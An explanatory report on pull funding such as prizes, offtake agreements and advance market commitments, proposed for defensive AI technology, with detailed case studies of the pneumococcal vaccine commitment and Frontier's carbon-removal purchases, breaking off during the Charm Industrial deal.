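# Advance market commitments and other pull funding for defensive AI technology

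## How paying for results works

Pull funding is money that a sponsor pays only when someone delivers a specified result. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work in advance, whatever the result. Sponsors have used pull funding to obtain vaccines, private spacecraft and carbon dioxide removal. Several writers now propose it for defensive AI technology, which lowers risks that AI creates or worsens and need not use AI itself. Examples include a device that shows an outside inspector how a data centre is using its chips, a tool that repairs security flaws in software, and a monitoring network that detects a new pathogen before an outbreak spreads.

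In *Science*, a White House report on research policy, Kratsios (2026) called pull mechanisms powerful and underused. A grant covers researchers' time, equipment and supplies even if the project fails, whereas a pull mechanism pays for the outcome. Kratsios thought the case for pull mechanisms was strongest when the goal is clear but the path to it is not. He called the DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by the Pentagon's research agency, the most famous example. Pull mechanisms are poorly suited to open-ended, curiosity-driven research because nobody can specify the outcome in advance.

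Pull funding is attractive partly because the sponsor needs to know less. A grantmaker has to choose a team before the work starts, and researchers usually know more about their own chances than a review panel does. A sponsor who offers a reward only has to describe the product and recognise it when it arrives, though that can be hard. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) treats pull funding as a supplement to research grants, not a replacement for them.

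### The main instruments

A prize is a sum paid to whoever meets a stated goal first or best. The sponsor pays once, at the end, and losing entrants bear their own costs. A milestone payment goes to a supplier that passes an agreed intermediate test, so the sponsor pays in stages and shares the risk. If the project fails at stage four, the sponsor loses what it paid for the first three.

An offtake agreement is a contract with a named supplier to buy future output at an agreed price on delivery. *Kickstart Markets for Clean Energy Technologies* (Jacobs, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes such agreements as covering repeated orders over a long period, such as ten years. Its example is British Airways, which agreed in 2021 to buy 7,500 tons of a low-carbon fuel additive a year from the producer LanzaJet. Lenders like these contracts because they remove the risks that too few customers will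 buy and that the price will fall. British Airways also gave LanzaJet working capital to build its plant, which is push funding.

A purchase guarantee is a promise to buy a set volume, or to buy at a minimum price whatever other buyers don't take. Under one American farm programme, the government would buy butter whenever the market price dropped below $1.05 a pound. Sellers could still sell elsewhere for more. The guarantor bears the risk of weak demand and may be left with a large stock of goods.

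An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes at scale, if it meets a specification, which is a written list of required properties. Any supplier whose product meets the specification can collect. In the version that Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed in 2004, donors subsidise each dose of a new vaccine that a poor country buys until the fund runs out, and in return the manufacturer accepts a low price afterwards. Donors first tried this with a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, and a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe later adapted the idea to carbon removal under the name Frontier. Few other AMCs exist, and in August 2026 the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, attributed this to their high cost, slow design work and a shortage of institutions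 able to run them.

| Instrument | Who can collect | When money moves | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Any entrant, usually the first or the best | Once, after judges confirm the result | Entrants, including all the losers |
| Milestone payment | The supplier under contract | In stages, after each test | Supplier and sponsor together |
| Offtake agreement | A named supplier | On each delivery | Supplier and its lenders, unless the buyer prepays |
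| Purchase guarantee | Suppliers that the guarantee covers | On delivery, or when the price falls below the floor | Supplier for technical failure, buyer for weak demand |
| Advance market commitment | Any supplier that meets the specification | On each purchase, until the fund runs out | Developers and their investors |

The last cell of the table is debatable. Jacobs and colleagues write that the buyer in an AMC takes on technology risk because it commits to something unproven. Ho and Taylor (2021), in *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, write that private developers bear that risk, and consider this the main economic advantage of an AMC. The two accounts are about different losses. If nobody succeeds, the developers lose their money, while the buyer keeps its money but loses the years it spent waiting. When the buyer needs a defence against a fast-moving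 danger, that delay may be the bigger loss.

To support their view, Ho and Taylor cite Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that defaulted on about $500 million in government-backed loans. They argue that under an AMC, Solyndra would have had to borrow from private lenders to build its factories, and if it had failed, another company could have taken up the commitment. That seems right, but private lenders might have refused, and the promise of future sales might then have produced no factory.

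People use these labels loosely. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million vaccine doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. This was an offtake agreement by the definitions above, because it was made with a named supplier, but commentators often list it among AMCs.

A prize can go to a product that satisfies the letter of the rules but is of little use to anyone. The original AMC guarded against this by having the recipient country pay a small part of the price. If the country does not want the product, it does not buy it, and the subsidy stays in the fund. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) compares this copayment to a kill switch. The copayment is most valuable when the product is a distant target and nobody can yet write a complete specification.

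### Why a useful defence may lack buyers

Even a valuable protective technology may need a special promise of payment, because markets supply too little innovation. The Center for Global Development gives four reasons for this. Much of the benefit may go to people who never buy the product. Imitators may copy it and compete the profit away. A few large buyers, usually governments, may bargain the price below what is needed to recover the cost of research. Political pressure may also keep prices low, especially in a crisis. The gap between a product's value to society and its price can be very large. The think tank cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

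All of these problems affect defensive AI technology. Someone who repairs a flaw in a free software library protects every company that uses it, and most of those companies will pay nothing. A new method for checking what a chip is doing becomes easier to imitate once the inventor has published enough detail for outsiders to trust it. Its customers might be two or three governments and a handful of AI developers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, adds that AI companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but that the harm to the public could be far greater than the companies' own losses. In 2025, IFP estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment accounted for about 2% of published AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in spending.

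Grants can deal with spillovers and imitators reasonably well, since they pay the researcher no matter who benefits later. The large buyer creates a different problem, which economists call hold-up. It comes from the order in which things happen.

Suppose a firm can develop a security device for $30 million, and that technical success is certain. Making the devices will cost another $10 million, and the only customer, a government, values them at $100 million. Before the research begins, any price between $40 million and $100 million would leave both sides better off. Once the firm has spent the $30 million, it can't recover that money by refusing to sell, so it gains from any price above $10 million. The government can offer $20 million and expect the firm to accept. A firm that expects this won't start the research, and the government will go without devices that it values at $100 million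 and that would have cost $40 million to develop and make.

Kremer and colleagues built their formal model of AMCs around this situation. The firm first pays for research and a factory, then bargains over the remaining gains, which are split according to each side's bargaining strength. The firm gets a fraction *β* of the difference between the product's value and its production cost, so it invests only if that share would cover its research and factory costs. If *β* is one quarter, the firm in the example would get a quarter of $90 million, or $22.5 million. That is less than the $30 million it would have to spend first, so it doesn't invest.

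A binding promise commits the buyer to a price before the firm spends anything, while the firm can still walk away. The buyer then cannot use the firm's sunk costs to bargain the price down later. This protection depends on how binding the promise is. In the model, the donor puts the money in escrow, where it can serve no other purpose. Kremer and colleagues show that if the donor can redirect the money, the basic design gives the firm no incentive to invest, because the subsidy becomes one more thing to bargain over. Letting the firm sue over a diversion would restore the incentive.

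Governments find it difficult to commit money beyond an election cycle. In July 2026, the budget memorandum *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) told federal agencies to expand their use of prizes and to consider AMCs, which were to be "subject to available appropriations". A developer whose research will take six years therefore has to guess whether several future Congresses will provide the money. Foundations can make long commitments more easily, which is one of the Center for Global Development's arguments for having them go first.

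Even a fully binding promise can leave companies with too little reason to build production capacity. Suppose a fund pays a fixed subsidy per unit until it is empty, and only one company makes the product. That company can build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly. A bigger factory would bring in the same money sooner, but in Kremer and colleagues' model the company gains nothing by building one if the fund earns interest in the meantime. They therefore recommend tying each supplier's share of the fund to the capacity it commits. This matters most for products that are nearly ready, which need production capacity more than research.

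### How large the payment must be

Let *R* be the cost of the research, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *F* the total payment on success, and *C* the cost of producing what the buyer ordered, including any new factory. A developer that cares only about its average return will take part if

*p* × (*F* − *C*) ≥ *R*

The chance of success times the payment net of production cost must cover the research cost. Research that costs $40 million and has a 20% chance of success needs a net payment of at least $200 million, because 20% of $200 million is $40 million. If production costs a further $50 million, the sponsor has to promise $250 million. The payment is much larger than the research cost because four in five such projects fail and collect nothing. A successful developer will show a profit of $160 million, which critics can point to, but averaged over successes and failures, the sponsor pays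 $40 million per project on top of production costs, the same as if it had paid for the research by grant.

The condition leaves out time. If the money arrives five years after the research spending, and the developer's investors want 10% a year, the $200 million becomes about $322 million. In the 2026 blog post *AI safety prizes*, Delaney counts delay as an advantage for sponsors, who can keep their money invested and pay later out of the gains. One reader replied that this works only if the sponsor expects better returns than the developer does. That seems correct, because otherwise the developer discounts the promised payment by at least as much as the sponsor earns by waiting.

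It also leaves out risk and researchers' lack of money. Delaney notes that some capable researchers cannot fund years of work in the hope of a reward, or will not take the risk, and suggests combining push and pull funding. In the example, a $20 million research grant would halve the net payment the developer needs, to $100 million. The forum essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* suggests that investors could back contestants in exchange for shares, as they do with other risky companies. They would presumably do so only if the promised sum were large and the rules for winning it were clear.

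Competition raises the payment that developers need to break even on average, because a developer that succeeds may have to share it. Suppose several developers each spend $40 million, each has an independent 20% chance of success, and those that succeed split a single payment equally. Each developer's expected payment would be the same if one successful developer, chosen at random, received the full amount.

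| Developers | Each one's expected share of the payment | Net payment needed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $200 million | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | $222 million | 36% |
| 5 | 13.4% | $297 million | 67% |
| 10 | 8.9% | $448 million | 89% |

Going from one developer to five raises the promised payment by about half and more than triples the chance of getting the product, which is a decent bargain for a sponsor who badly wants it. The bargain depends on the developers trying different approaches. If two developers use the same method and succeed or fail together, each expects only half the payment, so the promise must double to $400 million while the chance of success stays at 20%.

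Sponsors may also want a second supplier to enter later, to keep prices down and protect against supply interruptions. Kremer and colleagues warn that holding money back for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. If the sponsor in the example reserves a quarter of a $200 million fund, a lone pioneer can expect 20% of $150 million, or $30 million, which is too little to cover its research.

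Some famous prizes appear to break the condition. Kratsios cites a $10 million prize for private suborbital spaceflight that drew hundreds of millions of dollars in research spending from the competing teams. Even a guaranteed $10 million would not have justified that spending, so the teams or their backers must have been counting on something else, such as fame, enjoyment, or a later business in space tourism. Kratsios and Vought now want federal prizes to attract at least three private dollars for each public one. That target is sensible when developers can later sell to a commercial market, but poor for a defence that lacks buyers, because the sponsor's payment may be the developer's only income from it.

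A sponsor rarely knows *R* or *p*, and AI tools may be changing research costs while the sponsor drafts the contract. Kremer and colleagues argue that when a product's benefits far exceed its cost, the sponsor should err on the side of paying too much. Offering even slightly too little can mean that no one develops the product, which would be a bigger loss than the money wasted by overpaying.

### Speeding up protection relative to danger

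The case for spending such sums on defensive AI technology in particular rests on differential technology development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, define this as influencing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. A society might delay a technology that increases the risk, or bring forward a defence, safety feature or safer substitute that reduces it. They model this on climate policy, where governments have sped up the development of low-emission technologies. In the forum post that announced the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

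According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Pull funding helps only with the timing, and only to the extent of its additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the payment. For example, a prize for a tool that three companies were about to release anyway does not change the order in which technologies arrive.

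Timing matters more when AI speeds up research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automated AI research could bring offensive capabilities before the defences against them. It also notes that many capabilities serve both sides. For example, a system that finds software flaws can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. A sponsor therefore has to be careful about what it pays for. Paying for the discovery of flaws may speed up both sides, while paying for repairs in working software is more likely to favour the defender.

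How much accelerating defence can reduce risk varies by field. IFP thinks it may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can deploy new tools about as quickly as attackers can. It is less hopeful about parts of biology, where a pathogen could spread faster than anyone could install protective equipment, and there it would also restrict access to dangerous capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that light regulation combined with better defences would prevent catastrophe only if the defences worked in every relevant domain and against every weapon of mass destruction, which it does not expect. It accepts that defences could still avert some of the risks. IFP, by contrast, criticises the original idea for considering only the dangers of new technology and not what people lose when useful technology comes late.

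Proposals for pull funding in AI defence name fairly concrete products. Delaney rates compute verification, meaning ways to show an outsider how AI chips are being used without revealing confidential work, as the most promising. For example, a funder could commit to buying a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to running existing AI models, so its owner cannot train new ones there. Delaney also lists hardware security and cybersecurity, and *Pulling on AI safety with money* suggests paying for a cheap measure that makes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) less likely. IFP's proposed defensive projects include software repair, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended) and early detection of pathogens in wastewater. The Center for Global Development has designed a $3.5 billion commitment for antiviral drugs that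 work against many viruses.

The list also includes methods for making AI models themselves safe, though with less confidence. Delaney can imagine a prize worth billions of dollars for solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. But he doubts that anyone could write the technical specification, and would have a panel of researchers decide whether to award the prize.

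## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The first AMC paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. According to Gavi's final evaluation of the scheme, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), only one vaccine of the kind infants need was on sale in 2006. It covered strains common in rich countries, and its maker, Wyeth, sold almost all of it in North America and Europe. Vaccines that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late clinical trials.

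In 2004, Kremer and Glennerster instead wanted AMCs for diseases such as malaria, for which nobody had a vaccine. A year later, a working group at the Center for Global Development turned their idea into a practical proposal and recommended commitments for both near and distant targets. Kremer and colleagues think politics favours the near ones. A company with an almost finished product has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and politicians get little credit for a vaccine that arrives after they have left office.

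Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each. They launched the scheme on 12 June 2009 under Gavi, an international partnership that pays for vaccines in poor countries. The donors' money covered only a top-up on the price, and Gavi had to fund most of the rest. IP-Watch's *GAVI, Gates Deploy Industry-Favoured Incentive For Vaccines To Poor Countries* (2009) put the total at nearly $3 billion.

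### The contract

The World Bank held the donors' money, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, invited companies to bid for ten-year supply contracts. A specification set out which strains a vaccine had to cover and how the manufacturer had to package it. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification. If donors had judged the vaccines themselves, they could have read the specification too strictly and pressed a company for a lower price after it had built its factory, which is another form of the hold-up problem.

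The fund paid out only when a country ordered vaccine. Of the 73 eligible countries, only those that already vaccinated at least 70% of children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough could take part. They also had to pay a small share of the price, 20 cents a dose according to Kremer and colleagues. The contract therefore fixed the price but guaranteed little volume. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20%, 15% and 10% of the committed supply in the first three years, and after that the company's sales depended on what countries ordered.

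In return for a share of the fund, a company agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. The fund topped up the price to $7.00 a dose until the company had received its full share. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion equalled its share of a target of 200 million doses a year, according to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*.

The British company GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010 and committed to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so GSK earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The top-up was $3.50 a dose, so this covered about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million GSK had promised over ten years. Gavi rounds this share to 20%. If countries ordered every dose, GSK would receive $1.05 billion at the base price plus the $225 million, an average of $4.25 a dose.

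Gavi's *1st supply agreements* confirms the 15% and the $225 million, and lists the contracts from all five rounds of bidding:

| Signed | Supplier | Doses a year | Share of fund | Top-up money | Base price at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | 15% | $225 million | $3.50 |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | 15% | $225 million | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | 9% | $135 million | $3.50 |
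| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | 9% | $135 million | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | 12% | $180 million | $3.40 |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | 13% | $195 million | $3.40 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | 9.5% | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | 5% | $75 million | $2.00 |

Together the contracts covered 175 million doses a year and committed $1.31 billion of the fund. GSK and Pfizer, which bought Wyeth in 2009, earned $1.24 billion of that.

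### Near and distant targets

The original plan was simply for the fund to pay a subsidy on each dose until the money ran out. Economists advising the scheme, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, recommended tying the money to supply commitments instead. The three later explained why with a formal model.

When a vaccine is nearly finished, the company has already paid for most of the research and mainly has to decide how large a factory to build. Kremer and colleagues show that without an AMC the factory will be too small, because the company bears its whole cost but keeps only a fraction *β* of the gains from selling the vaccine. Suppose a dose costs $1 to make and the factory adds another $1 per dose. Ideally, the company would keep expanding as long as the donor valued one more dose at over $2. If *β* is one quarter, the company recovers the $1 of factory cost only if the dose yields $4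 in gains beyond its $1 production cost, so it stops expanding when the value of another dose falls to $5.

A plain subsidy fund does not correct this, because a single supplier can collect all of it slowly from a small factory. At $3.50 a dose, a factory making 30 million doses a year would empty a $225 million fund in a little over two years, and one making 10 million would take more than six, but with interest the two payouts are worth the same today. Let *π*(*Q*) be the profit that the company would make without an AMC from a factory with capacity *Q*, and let *S* be the size of the fund. With the fund, the company's profit is

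*π*(*Q*) + *βS*

Because the second term does not contain *Q*, the company builds the same factory as before, and the donor has spent *S* for nothing. In the model, adding suppliers doesn't solve this problem with the plain fund.

The contract that donors eventually used made the payment depend on capacity. If *T* is the target capacity, then up to that target the company's profit is

*π*(*Q*) + *βS* × *Q*/*T*

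Under the pneumococcal contract, a supplier with a bigger factory could promise more doses and earn a larger share of the fund. Each extra million doses a year brought it another $7.5 million in top-ups, so a supplier that promised 10 million doses a year earned $75 million, and one that promised 30 million earned $225 million.

The model also supports a stricter contract, which would pay the subsidy only if the company reached the ideal level of output. Paying for the factory itself would be simpler, but the company might then sell the building, or put up a shabby one and abandon it. Paying for delivered doses avoids that problem.

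If nobody has invented the vaccine yet, the company must first decide whether to begin. Assuming that the research is sure to succeed, the company will begin if

*π*(*Q*) + *βS* ≥ *R*

where *R* is again the cost of research. What counts for this decision is the size of the fund, and the way it pays out matters much less. Suppose research costs $300 million, the company expects a profit of $200 million without a fund, and *β* is one half. A plain fund of $200 million would be just enough to start the research, although it would do nothing to enlarge the factory. A sponsor who also wants high output still needs a term that rewards capacity.

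A distant target is also harder to specify, so the copayment matters more. In the model, money can leave the fund only through a purchase, so the donor would be tempted to approve even a useless product that met the written rules, then split the money with the company. The copayment prevents this because a recipient country has no reason to pay even a few cents for a useless product, so the company has to do the research.

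When a product is almost ready, the company knows roughly what it costs to make, but the donor does not. The economists advising on the pneumococcal scheme interviewed companies and consultants and still couldn't narrow the plausible range of costs very much. A donor can offer enough to satisfy a high-cost supplier and risk overpaying a low-cost one, or it can offer less and accept fewer doses if costs turn out to be high. Early in research, neither side knows the eventual cost, so the company has less of an advantage. Kremer and colleagues find that this can make a distant product the better deal for the donor, even after paying for the research.

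The same distinction applies to defensive AI technology. A security tool that already works but has been installed by few organisations resembles the pneumococcal vaccine, and a sponsor should pay for deployment at scale. For a device that nobody has built, the sponsor would need to offer enough to justify the research and find a way to test whether the device is useful, beyond checking that it meets the written specification.

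### Results

Supply to the eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year by 2016. By the end of 2020, UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses. Kremer and colleagues put the number of children immunised at more than 150 million and deaths averted at 700,000. They cite an estimate that, at the scheme's initial prices, the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life saved.

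By 2018 nearly half of young children in the eligible countries were receiving all three doses, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. The figure would have been higher if India had joined earlier. It introduced the vaccine in 2017, at first in only five states. Worldwide, 67% of one-year-olds had received three doses in 2024, according to Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026).

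The base price fell slowly, from $3.50 a dose in 2010 to $3.05 in 2017 and $2.90 in 2019. Other buyers paid far more. In 2019, lower-income countries in the Americas paid at least $12 a dose, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137.

The vaccine averted an estimated 700,000 deaths, but only some of these can be credited to the AMC. Gavi had decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine, before donors pledged any money to the AMC, so it would presumably have bought some doses anyway.

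To estimate the AMC's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in the eligible countries by coverage worldwide and tracked how quickly the two rates converged. The rates converged almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread at the pace of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

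This is a single comparison between two vaccines that differed in the diseases they prevent, their manufacturers and how enthusiastic health officials were about them. There were few alternatives. Three of the other vaccines Gavi was introducing at the time were old products, rich countries rarely used the yellow fever vaccine, and the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) goes to older children, whom health services find harder to reach. The measure also compares eligible countries with the world as a whole, so slow uptake in middle-income countries outside the scheme would make the eligible countries appear to catch up faster. The high price of the pneumococcal vaccine in those middle-income countries may have had this effect.

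Other evaluations reached similar results with similar reservations. According to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, the mid-term study, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), found that coverage was three to four times that of the rotavirus vaccine and of an older vaccine against Hib, another cause of meningitis, at the same stage. But the WHO had strongly recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before the AMC began, and other programmes were helping countries to introduce it. Donors had also chosen pneumococcus partly because the disease was so deadly and vaccines were almost ready, which would have sped up the vaccine's spread even without an AMC.

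In the final evaluation, the consultancy Dalberg interviewed 71 people and found that few national decision-makers knew much about the AMC. Countries had introduced the vaccine for reasons other than its stable long-run price, which Gavi had expected to persuade them. If the AMC sped up adoption, it probably did so mainly by getting companies to produce more vaccine.

Kremer and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the AMC's effect. They argue that the vaccine is so valuable that even a small chance of speeding up its adoption would have justified the cost. Rough arithmetic supports this. If the AMC caused only a tenth of the gap between the two vaccines, it would have saved around 1.3 million years of healthy life. The cost would have been $1.31 billion in top-ups, plus under $100 million to buy and deliver the extra doses, or about $1,100 per year of healthy life. That is below $1,638,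 the income per person in the eligible countries in 2009 and the WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective programme, but much more than the $150 for the cheapest alternative in their calculations. Even a weak effect could therefore have made the AMC a reasonable use of money, though not the best one.

### Vaccines and factories already on the way

Critics point out that the AMC's first official objective was to speed up development of suitable vaccines, and that the first two suppliers needed little help. GSK's vaccine reached the market in 2009, and American regulators approved Pfizer's in 2010. Gavi's evaluators found no evidence that the AMC accelerated research on new vaccines. All five manufacturers they interviewed said it had made no substantial difference to the speed of their work.

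The usual reply is that the contract rewarded production and should be judged on that. GSK reported investing $400 million in capacity and Pfizer more than $100 million, and GSK said that the AMC had given it additional confidence to do so. Both companies had planned part of this expansion before the launch, but the AMC may still have influenced those plans, because donors had spent years designing it in public and had pledged the money in 2007. The evaluators thought that this long preparation influenced Pfizer's decision. Because a promise can change a company's plans before anyone signs it, it is very difficult to measure afterwards how much investment the promise caused.

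Packaging is the clearest case of the AMC leading to investment that would not otherwise have happened. Pfizer and GSK each developed a four-dose vial, which costs less and takes up less refrigerator space per dose than single-dose vials. They had to add a preservative, repeat stability tests and obtain new approvals. One company told the evaluators that it did not think it would have made the investment without the AMC.

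The extra capacity came too late to prevent shortages in the first three or four years, and some countries had to postpone their vaccination programmes. Gavi and UNICEF also repeatedly predicted more demand than materialised, and in its English summary of the evaluation Gavi called the forecasts "structurally optimistic". Manufacturers paid to hold unsold stock and stopped trusting the predictions. The contract's small purchase guarantee left them exposed to the risk of low demand, and companies may ask for higher prices to cover it next time.

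### Whether donors overpaid

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2020) argued that the designers had too little information about production costs and too few people with experience of the vaccine industry. It thought that with better data they could have set a price ceiling below $3.50 and still attracted suppliers. It also worried that countries would struggle to afford the base price once they became too rich to qualify for Gavi's support.

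The sums partly support this complaint. Pfizer and GSK earned $1.24 billion in top-ups, more than twice the roughly $500 million they reported investing in capacity, and GSK's new factory in Singapore also supplied other markets. The top-ups therefore seem to have done more than compensate the companies for new factories, though this does not prove that they overcharged, because the base price may have been above or below the cost of production.

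Kremer and colleagues reply that production cost is the wrong measure because a donor has to offer enough for the company to take part. A company may hold out for more than its costs because it fears that richer countries will demand the same low price. Their calculations for the vaccine also support their general advice to err on the side of paying too much.

They estimate that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life, or about 23 days. Paying $2.00 instead of $3.50 would have freed $1.50 a dose for other health programmes. At $1,638 for a year of healthy life, $1.50 buys about eight hours. The lower price would have been better only if the risk of companies refusing it was below 1.5%. If other programmes could save a year of healthy life for $150, donors should have accepted a refusal risk of up to 25%.

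This is a good argument for generosity when a refusal would be final, but here it probably would not have been. If Pfizer and GSK had turned down $2.00, the donors could have made a better offer, with a delay of perhaps a year or two. People would have died because of the delay, but far fewer than if the vaccine had been lost altogether, which is what the calculation assumes. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who had helped set the terms, concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, because both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90.

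### Late competition

Gavi expected a third supplier to push the price down. To leave room for one, UNICEF awarded less than the full forecast quantity in each of the first four rounds. The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, signed in June 2020, five years later than planned. Its price of $2.00 was almost a third below the previous low.

The subsidy did little to encourage price cuts before that, because it depended on how many doses a company committed to supply and not on what it charged. The fund raised the price of early doses to $7.00 whatever the base price was, so Serum received a $5.00 subsidy on each and would collect its $75 million after 15 million doses. A company that cut its price got its subsidy sooner but didn't get a larger one. When Pfizer lowered its price in 2013, Gavi had to guarantee 80% of the quantities under contract for 2013 to 2015 in return.

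Kremer and colleagues suggest that the money held back may have helped to bring Serum in, but they add that its vaccine also received substantial push funding, so it's difficult to say how much the AMC contributed. According to Gavi's evaluators, the Gates Foundation gave Serum a grant that came with a confidential agreement on price and volume. A larger subsidy would not have removed the obstacles that Serum and another developer, SK Chemicals of South Korea, faced. Serum blamed its delay on the difficulty of making the vaccine and on regulatory problems in India, where clinical trials took eight or nine years. SK Chemicals gave up after losing a patent dispute with Pfizer.

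Kremer and colleagues think that awarding the whole fund faster, rather than waiting for competitors, might have protected more children in the early years, when vaccine was scarce. They think the main benefit of Serum's entry is lower prices outside the eligible countries and after the AMC's end. Those lower prices are arriving slowly. In July 2026, Stop Pneumonia told governments in *Dear Health Ministers…Secure PCV 2026* (2026) that many countries were still locked into purchasing arrangements made before cheaper vaccines came on the market.

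Serum's contract brought competition, but donors closed the fund and withdrew the unallocated money two days after Serum signed, as Usher (2020) reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*. By the contract figures, $187.5 million was left, and most or all of it went to Covid-19 vaccines. Biological E of India and Merck of the United States also had pneumococcal vaccines approaching the market, but the fund had no money left for them.

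## Frontier's purchases of carbon removal

Rachel Glennerster and Christopher Snyder, two of the economists behind the vaccine commitment, later helped a group of companies adapt it to carbon removal, which hardly anyone wanted to buy. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example in deep wells or in rock. In April 2022, Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey launched Frontier with a commitment to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030. Frontier, which Stripe owns, chooses suppliers and negotiates contracts on the buyers' behalf.

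Unlike the pneumococcal vaccine, which poor countries wanted but couldn't pay enough for, carbon removal gives the company paying for it very little, because the benefit goes to everyone. Companies can also usually meet their climate pledges more cheaply in other ways. According to Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), a guide by one of the people who launched Frontier, all buyers together had spent only about $30 million on carbon removal before the launch. The organisers approached nearly 100 companies, and most weren't interested. Those that joined had already made climate pledges, could afford high early prices, and had an employee who argued for the idea.

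The organisers estimated, very roughly, that bringing several methods below $100 a ton would cost tens of billions of dollars. They couldn't raise that much, so they aimed for $1 billion. They hoped this would be enough to get companies started while governments created a lasting market, by buying removal themselves or making polluters buy it. If governments don't create one, the guide concedes, Frontier may turn out to be "a bridge to nowhere".

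### Prepurchases and offtake agreements

Frontier wants methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years and have a path to costing less than $100 a ton and removing more than half a billion tons a year. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* adds other criteria, such as not competing for farmland and not taking credit for removal that would have happened anyway. Suppliers must meet the storage standard from the start, but they can be small and expensive at first if Frontier's experts believe they could become large and cheap.

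Buyers pay early-stage companies before delivery, typically $500,000 for a small number of tons, in a deal called a prepurchase. Because the money arrives before anyone knows whether the method works, a prepurchase is closer to a research grant than to pull funding. Some early deals combined grant-like payments with pull funding. In the first round, in June 2022, Stripe paid six companies $2.4 million and promised another $5.4 million if they reached technical milestones, according to *Writing*, Frontier's archive of announcements.

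Most of the money goes into offtake agreements with companies that are ready to build, and these agreements pay only on delivery. Each buyer signs its own copy of a contract that Frontier has negotiated. Frontier's *How to participate* sets the minimum commitment for members at $10 million before 2030.

Frontier's buyers sign an agreement that fixes their total commitment and how much of it Frontier can use each year. Frontier doesn't hold this money in escrow, whereas Kremer and colleagues' model used escrow to keep donors from spending their money on something else. A supplier with an offtake agreement has an enforceable contract, but a company still developing its method has to trust that the buyers will stay and that Frontier will choose it.

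### The agreement with Charm Industrial

Frontier (2023) announced its first offtake deal in May 2023, with Charm Industrial. Charm collects waste from farms and forests and heats it without oxygen to make a carbon-rich oil. It then pumps the oil into deep wells, where it solidifies. Charm had already delivered 6,160 tons of removal from pilot operations. Frontier's staff and 50 outside reviewers assess candidates for offtake deals.

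The buyers agreed to pay $53 million for 112,000 tons between 2024 and 2030, an average of $473 a ton. The price falls by at least 37% over the period, and could fall by 75% if Charm expands as planned and government incentives grow. If Charm delivers 16,000 tons every year and the price drops in equal steps, a 37% fall would take the price from about $580 to $366 a ton, and a 75% fall from about $757 to $189. Even the lowest price is almost twice Frontier's long-term target.

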